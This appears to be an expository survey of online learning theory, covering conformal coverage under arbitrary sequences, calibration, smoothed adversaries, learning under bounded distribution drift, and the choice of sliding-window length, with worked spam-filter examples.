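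Low regret alone does not guarantee the right coverage. Suppose we score a set's half-width with the pinball loss, which for a target miss rate of 10 per cent adds 0.9 for each unit by which the set is too narrow and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too wide. If every forecast is off by exactly 5 and the learner uses a half-width of 5 + 1/√t in round t, its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 20, or 0.002 per round, yet its sets cover every value instead of 90 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues adapted this example from earlier work and proved that a stricter quantity, linearised regret, does control coverage.

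A natural fix is to require short sets as well as coverage, but arbitrary data limit how well a learner can be guaranteed to do both. Srinivas gives an example in which all values lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has to cover half of them. During the first half of the stream, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. Afterwards they either spread out over the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. A fixed interval of length 0.01 covers half of the whole stream in the first case, and one of length 0.0001 does so in the second.

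The learner cannot tell the two futures apart until halfway. If it covers at least a quarter of all the values before then, its average length is at least 0.0025, which is 25 times too long for the second future. If it covers fewer, it has to cover more than a quarter of all the values afterwards. In the first future, that takes an average length of at least 0.25, which is also 25 times too long. Smaller scales can make this factor arbitrarily large.

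Srinivas proves that, on arbitrary data, a learner can keep its prediction sets within a constant factor of the length of the best fixed interval only if its miss rate exceeds the target by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the range of possible lengths. These extra misses are unnecessary when the data are exchangeable, so arbitrary data are harder for this problem, although they were no harder for Hedge.

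Principato and Stoltz treat coverage and average length as two scores in a repeated game. Their strategy attains the coverage target on every sequence and gives shorter sets when the data are less adversarial, and it requires no advance information about which case applies. On exchangeable data, its sets match the length of ordinary conformal sets. Against an unrestricted adversary, it cannot guarantee any length shorter than the full range.

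Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask how much the worst-case guarantee degrades prediction sets if the data turn out to be independent. Even for a perfect method, with a miss probability of exactly 10 per cent every round, the miss count has a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 rounds and 300 over a million. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step of 0.005 keeps the count within 181 of its target on a stream of any length. On a long enough stream, it therefore has to distort good sets to cancel chance variation in the count. Gui and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, enforcing the average does not degrade the sets as long as the permitted gap in the miss rate over T rounds shrinks no faster than 1/√T; any tighter limit does degrade them.

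Their own method attains the best possible rate by using the trivial sets. It outputs the full set when one more miss would break the limit, the empty set when one more hit would, and the ordinary conformal set otherwise. They leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while preserving the guarantee.

For independent data, one can also bound the error of each set separately. Gui and colleagues cite a result showing that, for continuous scores, the miss probability of an ordinary conformal set in round 10,000, given the past, differs from 10 per cent by only about half a percentage point on average. No comparable bound exists for arbitrary sequences, and in the alternating scheme the miss probability is always 0 or 1. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès derived bounds for shorter stretches of the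 stream, but they had to assume that the probability of coverage varies smoothly with the level to interpret these as bounds on local coverage.

### Calibrated forecasts against an adversary

A forecaster of rain is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and similarly for every other forecast. The calibration error is the sum, over all forecast values used, of the gap between the number of rainy days with that forecast and the number the forecast implies. A deterministic forecaster cannot keep this error small, because an adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, which forces an error of at least T/2 over T days. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that if the forecaster randomises and the adversary has to choose the weather before seeing the forecast, an error of order T^(2/3) is achievable on every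 sequence, so the error per day tends to zero. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663, while the best known lower bound has an exponent of about 0.544. For a smoother measure that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that the best possible error is of order √T. Even perfect calibration can be uninformative about tomorrow. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50 per cent has zero calibration error after every second day, while anyone who assumed that the pattern would continue could predict each day correctly.

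## What must be assumed about the inputs if the rule stays fixed?

When the rule is fixed but the inputs change, learning requires a limit on how narrowly the input distribution can concentrate. Every learner fails in the earlier binary search because each distribution there puts all its probability on a single score. If every permitted distribution spreads its probability a little, a learner can do almost as well as the best classifier in its class, even if the distribution changes every round.

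In each round, an adversary chooses an input distribution from a permitted family, and the input is drawn at random from it. Blanchard and Kpotufe call this a distributionally constrained adversary. If the family contains every distribution, the adversary is unrestricted. If it contains only one, the inputs are independent draws from that distribution. In the agnostic setting, the adversary also chooses the labels, and the learner tries to keep its regret low.

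### Smoothed adversaries

A smoothed adversary may use any distribution that makes no event more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does, where σ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs are spam scores between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and σ = 0.1. The adversary can then use any density of at most 10. It can put all the scores between 0.7 and 0.8, but at most a tenth of them in any interval of width 0.01.

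This is enough to stop the binary search. The learner tracks the interval where the spam threshold could still lie and predicts as if the threshold were at the midpoint. Only scores inside the interval can cause a mistake, and each mistake at least halves the interval. For example, if the learner passes a message that scores below the midpoint and the message turns out to be spam, the threshold must be at or below that score.

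After k mistakes, the interval is at most 1/2^k wide, so the chance of a mistake in any later round is at most 10/2^k. This is below 1 per cent after 10 mistakes and below 1 in 100,000 after 20. In a million rounds, the learner makes at most about 24 mistakes on average, whereas an unrestricted adversary could force a mistake in every round. The bound of 24 counts the first 23 mistakes in full and adds about 1.2 for later ones, since each later round has at most a 10/2^23 chance of a mistake.

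Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, studied the agnostic version. They borrowed the idea from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had used to explain why the simplex method for linear optimisation is fast in practice despite its slow worst case. In their version, the adversary picks a score and a label, and then random noise shifts the score by up to γ/2 either way. They proved that some learner has an expected regret of at most

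2 + √(2T · (4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For a million messages and γ = 0.001, the bound is about 11,150, or 1.1 per cent of the messages. If the noise is a billion times smaller, the bound rises only to about 12,880.

The proof divides the line into bins of width γ/T³. Any two noisy scores share a bin with probability at most 1/T³, and there are fewer than T² pairs, so with probability at least 1 − 1/T no two scores share a bin. Thresholds in the same bin then disagree on at most one message, so there are only about T³/γ thresholds to compare. As with Hedge, the regret depends on the logarithm of that number.

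### From thresholds to other classes

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) extended this to every class of finite VC dimension d. A learner that knows the base distribution can keep its regret to roughly √(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))), and for some classes no learner can do much better.

Their learner runs Hedge on a finite list of classifiers called a cover. For every classifier in the class, the list contains one that disagrees with it with probability at most ε under the base distribution, and so at most ε/σ under any permitted distribution. For thresholds, the list can be 100,000 evenly spaced values. Any other threshold is within 0.000005 of one of them, so with densities up to 10, the two disagree on an average of at most 0.5 messages in 10,000. Hedge's regret on this list is at most 240, so its regret against any threshold chosen in advance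 is at most about 241.

But the best classifier in hindsight is not chosen in advance, and an adaptive adversary might steer many inputs into the region where some classifier and its stand-in disagree. Haghtalab and colleagues ruled this out by relating the adversary's inputs to independent ones. Suppose the adversary draws an input uniformly from a set S that has probability σ under the base distribution. Drawing k points from the base distribution and picking one at random from those in S gives an input with the same distribution. This fails only if none of the k points is in S, which happens with probability (1 − σ)^k.

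With σ = 0.1 and 200 draws per round, the chance of any such failure in 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 100,000. The adversary's 10,000 inputs are therefore almost certainly among two million independent draws from the base distribution, and the classical theory limits how many of these draws can fall in any region of disagreement. The argument covers all smoothed adversaries because every smoothed distribution is a mixture of even draws from sets with probability at least σ.

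### The exact condition

Smoothness is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Blanchard and colleagues call a family of distributions generalised smooth if there are a base distribution μ and a non-decreasing function ρ, with ρ(p) tending to 0 as p tends to 0, such that

P(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every event A and every permitted distribution P.

They proved that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under a family exactly when the family meets this condition.

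Three families of score distributions illustrate it:

- **Densities of at most 10 on [0, 1].** Under a uniform base, an event with base probability p has a probability of at most 10p. The family passes with ρ(p) = 10p.
- **All point masses.** Any base distribution gives some scores a probability of zero, because there are uncountably many scores. But for each of these scores, some permitted distribution gives it probability 1, so no suitable ρ exists and the family fails.
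- **Scores of the form c + u².** The adversary chooses c between 0 and 1, and chance draws u uniformly from the same range. The density has no upper limit near c, but an event of length ℓ still has a probability of at most √ℓ. With a uniform base on [0, 2], the family passes with ρ(p) = √(2p), although it is not smoothed for any σ under that base.

We can see why the condition is necessary by trying to build a base distribution. For a small ε, we start with any permitted distribution and keep adding others, each of which gives probability at least ε to some event that the distributions collected so far make very unlikely. If this process stops for every ε, a weighted mixture of the collected distributions works as the base. If for some ε it never stops, it yields infinitely many disjoint regions, each with probability at least ε/2 under some permitted distribution.

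In the second case, the adversary can use binary search again, but over fractions instead of scores. It assigns a fraction to each region, and each filter in the class flags every region whose fraction is at or below some cut-off. This class has a VC dimension of only 1. A round counts towards the search only if the input lands in the region the adversary is aiming for. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if each region can have probability ε, the learner makes at least εT/8 mistakes on average over T rounds, even though one fixed filter labels everything correctly. For ε = 0.2, that is 25,000 mistakes in a million rounds.

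The proof that the condition is sufficient sets aside the inputs on which a permitted distribution is too concentrated. For any small p, and under a mild condition on ρ, these inputs have a total probability of at most ρ(p), and the rest behave like the inputs of a smoothed adversary with σ = p/(2ρ(p)). In the third family above, if p = 0.00005, at most 1 per cent of rounds are set aside and the rest are treated as smoothed with σ = 0.0025.

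The theorem also shows that a weak guarantee implies a much stronger one. Suppose that, for every class of threshold filters under every ordering of the inputs, some learner's error rate tends to zero on realisable data, however slowly. Then the family must be generalised smooth, so every class of finite VC dimension has a regret bound with a definite rate, even on agnostic data.

### When only one class matters

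The condition is demanding because it covers every possible ordering. A learner that only needs thresholds on the usual spam score can tolerate more families, because two such thresholds disagree only on an interval. Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that for this class the inequality has to hold only for intervals, not for every event.

They found a similar simplification for linear filters, where the inequality has to hold only for slabs, the regions between two parallel planes. Projecting the inputs onto the direction perpendicular to the planes turns a slab into an interval. In a filter based on word counts, this projection is a weighted sum of the counts, so the question reduces to whether thresholds on such sums are learnable. One half of this reduction holds because a threshold on a weighted sum is itself a linear filter, so if the adversary can run the binary search along any one direction,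 linear filters are not learnable.

For example, suppose the adversary may choose any circle around the origin with a radius between 1 and 2, and the input is a uniformly random point on that circle. The circles are disjoint and each can carry probability 1, so the family is not generalised smooth. The adversary can use a binary search on the radius against a filter that flags points beyond a certain distance from the origin. But a strip of width 0.01 contains at most 4.5 per cent of any of these circles, and narrower strips contain less, so linear filters are learnable.

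For other classes, the answer can depend on whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. For an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and Kpotufe use a tree like Littlestone's, but with a distribution at each node instead of a single input. Under that distribution, the classifiers on the node's two branches must disagree with probability at least ε, and each classifier further down must nearly agree with the one on the branch it follows. A class of finite VC dimension is learnable exactly when, for each ε, the depth of these trees is bounded. An adaptive adversary can also use the inputs already drawn, so the condition for learnability then concerns "critical regions", the sets of inputs that let the adversary continue the game whichever label it gives them.

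To see the difference, suppose each message carries a string of numbers, and a reply copies the string and appends a random number between 0 and 1. A message is spam exactly when it lies on one particular chain of replies. The adversary chooses which string to reply to, but not the new number.

An oblivious adversary has to fix the chain in advance. The random numbers have probability zero of matching it, so a learner that never flags a message as spam makes no mistakes. An adaptive adversary can label each message by a coin toss and build the chain as it goes. After a spam label, it replies to that message, and after a legitimate label, it sends another reply to the last spam message. Some chain fits all the labels, but every prediction is wrong with probability one half. For linear filters, the same families are learnable against both kinds of adversary.

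### Learners that do not know the family

The midpoint learner was efficient because the base distribution was uniform, so halving the interval's width also halved its base probability. If most scores fall in a tiny region under the base distribution, many halvings may barely reduce the chance of a mistake. A learner that knows the base distribution can instead split the interval at the point that halves its probability.

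Learning is still possible without this knowledge. In the realisable setting, Blanchard and colleagues proved that empirical risk minimisation, which picks a classifier with the fewest errors on past data, has sublinear regret for every class of finite VC dimension under every generalised smooth family. In the agnostic setting, a more complicated algorithm called R-Cover has the same guarantee. Blanchard and Kpotufe also give a simple rule for linear filters in the realisable setting. There is one region where every linear filter that fits the past labels marks inputs as spam, and another where every such filter marks them as legitimate. The rule gives each new input the label of the nearer region, and it works for every family under which linear filters are learnable.

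Blanchard and Kpotufe call such learners optimistic, a term from Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017). An optimistic learner requires only that learning is possible, so if it fails, no other learner could have been guaranteed to succeed.

When the learner doesn't know the base distribution, the best possible regret against smoothed adversaries is about √(dT/σ) for general classes. With d = 1, σ = 0.0001 and a million rounds, this is 100,000, compared with about 4,800 when the learner knows the base distribution (ignoring constants and smaller factors).

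Running Hedge over a cover can also take too much computation. The standard bound on the cover's size is (41/ε)^d, which for d = 100 and ε = 0.01 is about 10^361 classifiers, far too many for Hedge. Empirical risk minimisation doesn't need a list of the cover's classifiers, but it can fail on agnostic data, because an adversary who can predict its choices can make it wrong every time, even if all messages are identical.

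*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) solved much of this problem by adding noise. Each round, the learner draws a new random number for every past example, adds it to the loss of classifiers that give that example one label, and subtracts it from the loss of those that give it the other. It then picks the classifier with the lowest total loss. The noise stops a single label from changing the choice too easily. The regret is about d√(T/σ), a factor of √d above the best possible, and the learner does not need to know the base distribution, σ or T. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) independently analysed a similar method for σ = 1, where the inputs are independent draws. Both methods assume that the learner can quickly find the best classifier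 on a weighted set of past examples. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that this ability does not make online learning tractable when the inputs are unrestricted, even for finite classes.

### Where the guarantees stop

These guarantees compare the learner with a single fixed classifier, so they give little protection when the rule changes. In the earlier example of the turning line, every learner had an error of at least Δ per round even though the inputs were independent draws from one distribution, the strictest case of smoothness.

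The condition can also hold but be too weak to be useful. If a computer stores spam scores in 32 bits, every distribution over them is smoothed relative to the uniform one, with σ = 1/2^32. For a learner that does not know the base distribution, the bound √(dT/σ) then exceeds T for roughly the first four billion rounds, even with d = 1.

A learner also cannot verify the condition from its data. Each distribution produces only one input, so 10,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 could have come from a uniform distribution or from 10,000 different point masses. Even if every past distribution was smooth, the next could be a point mass. Hanneke studied a related question, whether a process generates inputs from which some learner can learn every possible fixed rule, with an error rate that tends to zero. He argued that no statistical test can reliably answer this, even with unlimited data,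 so we have to assume that learning is possible.

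## How slow must change be for a sliding window to work?

A spam filter can rarely rely on a fixed rule, because spammers change what counts as a warning sign. A weaker assumption is that the whole distribution, both rule and inputs, changes slowly. A sliding window, which trains only on the most recent r examples, then works if the change per round is at most about ε³/d. Here d is the VC dimension and ε is the acceptable excess error over the best classifier in the class. If some classifier in the class is always right, a change of about ε²/d is slow enough. In the worst case, no method can tolerate much faster change.

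### The bounded-drift assumption

The assumption is that consecutive joint distributions differ by at most Δ in total variation distance, so no event's probability changes by more than Δ from one round to the next. The examples are still independent draws, one from each distribution. Peter Bartlett introduced this model in 1992. Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues (2010) point out in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift* that Bartlett's model includes Helmbold and Long's earlier one, in which only the rule drifts.

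Suppose the mail in one mailbox changes by at most 1 per cent a day, at an even pace, and the filter receives 1,000 labelled messages a day. Then Δ is 0.00001 per message. Distributions i rounds apart can differ by at most iΔ, so if the rule has no noise, spammers need at least 100,000 messages to reverse every label. The assumption rules out the sudden reversal that made prediction impossible earlier.

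### Balancing two errors

The bound on a window's error takes four steps, in which a classifier's current risk is its risk on the next message:

1. The example i rounds back came from a distribution within iΔ of the next one, so each classifier's risk in that round was within iΔ of its current risk. Averaged over a window of r examples, the gap is at most (r + 1)Δ/2, or roughly rΔ if we ignore the constant. This is the drift error.
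2. The training error on the window differs from the average risk over the window by about √(d/r), for every classifier in the class at once. This is the statistical error. The step requires independent examples, but they need not come from the same distribution.
3. Training error on the window therefore differs from current risk by at most about √(d/r) + rΔ.
4. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest training error on the window. That classifier can be worse than it looks by the amount in step 3, and the best classifier can be better than it looks by the same amount. The excess error is thus at most twice this amount.

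Leaving out constants,

excess error ≤ √(d/r) + rΔ.

A longer window lowers the statistical error and raises the drift error. The two are equal when r^(3/2) = √d/Δ, which gives

r = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), with each error equal to (dΔ)^(1/3).

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the same calculation. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is about 4,640 messages, or a little over four and a half days of mail, and each error is about 4.6 per cent. (The exact minimum of the sum is at a window 0.63 times as long, but the sum is only about 5 per cent smaller there.)

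These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which make a large difference to the guarantee. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) gives a bound that includes the constants. With a textbook estimate of the statistical error and 95 per cent confidence, the bound guarantees an excess error of at most 44 percentage points for a window of 4,640. The guarantee is tightest, at about 38 points, with a window of around 12,000. The 4.6 per cent figure therefore shows how the error scales with d and Δ, but does not predict the error of a particular filter.

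### When some classifier is always right

In the realisable setting, the statistical error is about d/r instead of √(d/r). The bound becomes d/r + rΔ, and the two errors are equal at

r = √(d/Δ), with each error equal to √(dΔ).

For the same d and Δ, the window is 1,000 messages and each error is 1 per cent.

The faster rate still applies, even though the rule moves during the window and perhaps no single classifier fits all 1,000 labels. The current rule's disagreement grows from 0 to 1 per cent from the newest label to the oldest, so it disagrees with at most about 5 of them on average. The best classifier's training error is therefore close to zero, which is enough for a statistical error near d/r.

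Hanneke and colleagues restate a theorem of Helmbold and Long that guarantees an error of at most ε if the window is long enough and the current rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε/24 of the window's labels on average. Because of the factor of 24, an average disagreement of 0.5 per cent guarantees only that the error is at most 12 per cent.

### What a badly chosen window costs

The table applies the two formulas, again without constants or logarithms, to windows that are ten times too short or too long.

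| Setting | Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic, too short | 464 | 14.7% | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| Agnostic, balanced | 4,640 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Agnostic, too long | 46,400 | 1.5% | 46.4% | 47.9% |
| Realisable, too short | 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Realisable, balanced | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Realisable, too long | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

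In the agnostic setting, keeping too much data is much worse than keeping too little, because the drift error grows in proportion to the window length while the statistical error falls only with its square root. Overestimating the drift rate Δ is therefore safer than underestimating it. A learner that assumes ten times the true rate uses a window 4.6 times too short, and its error bound rises by about 18 per cent. If it assumes a tenth of the true rate, the window is 4.6 times too long and the bound is more than two and a half times as large. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need an estimate of Δ, because it chooses the window length r from the data.

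The drift error of rΔ is a worst case in which every step goes in the same direction. If the distribution moves back and forth between two versions that differ by Δ, the drift error never exceeds Δ, and the learner can use all its data. If instead the distribution changes by 0.3 in one round and hardly at all in the others, a cap on every round must still be at least 0.3. The formula then gives a window of about five examples and an error bound above 100 per cent, so rare jumps need a different assumption.

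### How slow is slow enough?

Solving the error formulas for Δ gives the drift rates stated at the start of this section, about ε³/d in the agnostic setting and ε²/d in the realisable one. With d = 10 and an excess error of 1 per cent, Δ can be at most about 0.0000001 in the agnostic setting and 0.00001 in the realisable one. Halving the error requires drift to be eight times slower in the agnostic setting and four times slower in the realisable one.

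The error bound also depends on the class of classifiers. At the same drift rate, the earlier linear filter with d = 100 has an agnostic error bound of about 10 per cent instead of 4.6. A simpler class needs fewer examples, so its window can be shorter and more recent. However, its best classifier may be worse, and the excess error does not include this difference.

Since Δ is a rate per example, the learner can also lower it by collecting labels more often. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, give the example of an assembly line whose machines slowly slip out of alignment. Inspecting a product costs money and may destroy it, and the bounds indicate how often to inspect. In the mail example, ten times as many labelled messages a day would reduce Δ to 0.000001. The balanced window would then hold about 21,500 messages from only about two days,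 and each error would fall from 4.6 to 2.2 per cent. Ten more years of old mail would not reduce either error, because the window would exclude it.

### Why no method can do much better

Helmbold and Long proved that, in the realisable setting, no method can tolerate much faster drift than a sliding window can, at least for two common classes, linear classifiers and axis-aligned boxes. For these classes, the fastest drift that any learner can tolerate is a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power.

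Helmbold and Long explain the proof with water trucks on dusty roads. Suppose there are n roads of equal length, all dry at first. A truck sets off along each road, either spraying water or empty, with equal probability. In each round, the learner predicts whether a random point on the roads is wet. Any point ahead of a truck is dry. Seeing whether one point behind a truck is wet reveals whether that truck is spraying. But for the first point behind each truck, any prediction is wrong with probability one half.

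If there are ten roads and the trucks together pass a fraction 0.00001 of the total length each round, then after 1,000 rounds they have passed 1 per cent of it, and the next point lies behind a truck with probability 0.01. The expected number of earlier points that were already behind the same truck is one half, so with probability about 0.61 there were none. Every learner's expected error is therefore at least ½ · 0.01 · 0.61, or about 0.3 per cent. For n roads and a fraction Δ per round, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.3 · √(nΔ) after √(n/Δ) rounds. The possible wet stretches form a class of VC dimension n, so this bound matches the realisable rate up to a constant.

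A million rounds of data from before the trucks set off would not help, because every point was dry then. More history therefore cannot bring the error below a certain minimum. The earlier argument about the turning line gave a minimum of only Δ, which would be 0.001 per cent here, because it counted only the latest change. The minimum for the trucks is larger because it also counts changes from hundreds of earlier rounds that no example has yet revealed.

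*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proved that, in the agnostic setting, a drift rate of about ε³/(d · log(1/ε)) is slow enough and that no learner can tolerate more than a constant times ε³/d. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed the logarithm, so the rates (dΔ)^(1/3) and √(dΔ) are both exact up to constants.

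An example shows why the agnostic floor is higher. Suppose messages come in ten equally common kinds, each of which is spam half the time at first. Over the last 2,000 rounds, each kind's spam probability rises or falls by 0.00001 per round, with the direction chosen once at random for each kind, until it is either 52 or 48 per cent. The best filter then flags the kinds at 52 per cent and errs on 48 per cent of messages.

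Each kind has appeared only about 200 times in those rounds. Its observed share of spam varies by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, while the drift has shifted that share by an average of only 1 point. Even a learner that uses the examples as well as possible picks the wrong label for about 37 per cent of the kinds. Each wrong label adds 4 points to the error rate on that kind, so the excess error is about 1.5 points, five times the floor in the truck example at the same d and Δ.

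In general, the change after r rounds is rΔ. With about r/d examples of each kind, a change much smaller than √(d/r) is hard to distinguish from chance, so the drift can remain hard to detect until rΔ is about √(d/r), which is the same equation that determined the best window.

The trade-off also applies beyond classification, to estimating the distribution itself. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error in the same way and proves that using the best window is optimal up to constants for a wide range of drift patterns. In this setting, the statistical error depends on how many values the distribution covers.

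### Ignoring change that affects no classifier

Total variation distance includes changes that make no difference to any classifier under consideration. If a filter uses only a spam score, a change in the length of messages does not matter as long as scores and labels go together as before. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore replace total variation with discrepancy, the largest difference in risk between two distributions over all classifiers in the class:

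disc(P, Q) = the largest value of |risk of h under P − risk of h under Q|, over every h in the class.

For error rates, the discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance and can be far smaller. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a rectangle 2 units wide and 100 high, running from −1 to 99 on the vertical axis, and later over a rectangle of the same size and horizontal position, running from −99 to 1. The rectangles overlap in only a fiftieth of their area, so the total variation distance is 0.98. But if every classifier in the class is a threshold on the horizontal coordinate, and one of them gives the true labels both before and after the shift, no classifier's risk changes. The discrepancy is therefore 0, and the old data are as useful as new data. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use this example with rectangles of any height, for which the total variation distance can be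 arbitrarily close to 1.

The derivation of the window used total variation only to bound how much a classifier's risk can change, so it still holds if Δ instead bounds the discrepancy between consecutive distributions. If the bound on discrepancy is a thousand times smaller than the bound on total variation, the best window is a hundred times longer and the error bound is ten times lower.

A second version of discrepancy requires no labels. It compares how often each pair of classifiers disagrees under the two input distributions, which a learner can estimate given enough unlabelled inputs from each. This version bounds the change in risk only if the same classifier in the class gives the true labels under both distributions. It cannot detect real drift. In the earlier link example, it would be 0 after the real drift because the share of messages with a link stayed the same.

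The version of discrepancy that uses labels is more useful for a guarantee, but it is hard to measure on a stream. Mazzetto and Upfal point out that methods for estimating discrepancy need several examples from each distribution, and a drifting stream may supply only one. So a cap on discrepancy is still an assumption, though a weaker one than a cap on total variation.

Crammer and colleagues relax the assumption about inputs further. They let an adversary choose a different input distribution every round, provided that two "near" classifiers never disagree with probability above λ. Each round the rule may move only to a near one, apart from a limited number of jumps. For a list of N classifiers, their learner cuts the stream into blocks of m rounds and restarts an algorithm such as Hedge in each block. Its regret per round is about √(ln N / m) + mλ/2, which is the same trade-off as before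 with ln N in place of d and λ in place of Δ. With 100 filters and λ = 0.00001, the best blocks have about 3,600 rounds and the average regret is roughly 5 per cent, ignoring constants. The rule must therefore change slowly, but the inputs can change quickly provided they do not concentrate where near classifiers disagree, a condition much like the smoothness conditions for a fixed rule.

### The cost of fast computation

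The window method assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest errors on the window. For linear classifiers, this search can take time exponential in the number of features. Without label noise, Helmbold and Long avoid the search by using a short window of about 1/√Δ examples. For Δ = 0.00001 this is 316 examples, of which the current rule contradicts only about half an example on average. There is therefore a good chance that some linear classifier fits them all, and if one does, linear programming can find it quickly. However, the error is then about d√Δ instead of √(dΔ), or 3.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent for d = 10.

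Noisy labels make the problem harder, because even a short window will contain labels that no linear classifier fits. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, June 2026) gives the first fast algorithm with a useful guarantee for this case. Under Massart noise, each label flips with a probability that can depend on the input and the round but never exceeds some η below one half.

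They first showed that, with unlimited computing time, a learner can achieve an excess error of √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors, for any class of VC dimension d. They also proved a matching lower bound for linear classifiers. The best excess error thus scales with the square root of Δ, as in the realisable setting. With d = 10, Δ = 0.00001 and at most 30 per cent noise, it is about 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for the agnostic rate.

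Bounded noise helps because a classifier that disagrees with the true rule on a fraction p of inputs has an excess error of at least (1 − 2η)p. A classifier with nearly optimal error must therefore agree with the true rule almost everywhere, and the examples on which they agree add no chance variation to the comparison between them. This advantage disappears as η approaches 50 per cent. In the example with d = 10, the square-root formula gives 4.6 per cent when η is about 47.7 per cent, which is no better than the agnostic rate. The ten kinds of message above were spam between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, so their labels are even noisier.

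The fast algorithm assumes that, once the inputs are scaled to length 1, none lies within a distance γ, called the margin, of the boundary between the two labels. It works in blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. During the first half of each block, it adjusts a linear classifier a little after every example and keeps every version. It then picks the version with the fewest errors on the second half and predicts with it throughout the next block.

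The error is at most about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, so the part due to drift scales with the cube root of Δ. For Δ = 0.00001, the cube root is 2.2 per cent and the square root is 0.32 per cent. Dividing by a margin γ of 0.1 raises these to 22 and 3.2 per cent. The bound uses the noise cap η, but the best classifier may have a lower error if most inputs have less noise than the cap allows. Ma and colleagues could replace η with the best classifier's error only when the noise is the same for every input.

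They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid the cube root, even with this uniform noise. In their hard case, the true label is positive for every input until shortly before the end, when a small region of negative labels starts to grow in an unknown direction. Each observed label is wrong with probability one third. A learner with low enough error could be used to detect this drift, but Ma and colleagues proved that no low-degree polynomial test can detect it reliably. Such a test computes a polynomial of limited degree from the data and compares the result with a threshold, and many known algorithms amount to tests of this kind.

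The proof covers one family of algorithms and extends to all fast algorithms only under a widely used but unproved conjecture. The evidence also settles only how the error depends on Δ. As the margin γ shrinks, the guaranteed upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/γ, while the lower bound grows only like γ^(−1/6), so a fast algorithm might still achieve much lower error when the margin is small.

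## Can the window length be chosen without knowing the rate of change?

A learner can choose its window from the data alone, with an error guarantee at most a constant factor worse than the best window's. The balanced window in the previous section depends on the drift rate Δ, which someone running a spam filter doesn't know. In *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, Hanneke and Yang (2015) left open whether a learner could match that window without being told the drift rates. Mazzetto and Upfal solved the problem in 2023.

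### Doubling the window until the averages disagree

Suppose we want to estimate the current error rate of one fixed filter. Let S(r) be a noise term, a bound on how far the filter's average error over the last r examples can stray from its expected value by chance. It shrinks roughly like 1/√r. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare the average error over the last r examples with the average over the last 2r.
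3. If the two differ by at most 4 · S(r), double r and go back to step 2.
4. If they differ by more, or if the stream holds fewer than 2r examples, stop and use the last r.

A million examples require at most 19 comparisons. To train a filter rather than test one, the learner makes the same comparison for every classifier in the class and looks at the largest difference. It can find this difference by flipping the labels of the newer r examples and searching for the classifier with the fewest errors on all 2r. Under the original labels, that classifier does well on the older half and badly on the newer half, so its error rate has changed the most. This shortcut requires the class to contain the opposite of each of its classifiers. Once the algorithm stops, the learner trains on the last r examples as usual.

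### Why this nearly matches the best window

The algorithm avoids choosing a window that is too long or too short by comparing two averages over many examples, without estimating how far today's distribution is from an older one.

One danger is that the window grows too long. Doubling it lowers the noise term from S(r) to about 0.71 · S(r). If the observed averages differ by at most 4 · S(r), the expected averages differ by at most about 5.7 · S(r), since chance can hide at most S(r) + S(2r). The drift error therefore rises by at most 5.7 · S(r). Mazzetto and Upfal work with the bound

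21 · S(r) + drift error.

Doubling the window lowers the first part of the bound by about 6.2 · S(r), which is more than any rise in the second part. The bound therefore never gets worse while the averages agree, which is why the factor of 21 is used.

The other danger is stopping too soon. If the observed averages differ by more than 4 · S(r), the expected averages differ by more than 2 · S(r), so some distribution among the last 2r must be more than S(r) away from the current one. Every window of 2r or more examples contains that distribution. Its bound, which counts the largest gap inside the window, is therefore at least S(r), and the algorithm's own bound is at most 22 times as large. (The printed proof gives 21, but its last line adds 21 and 1.)

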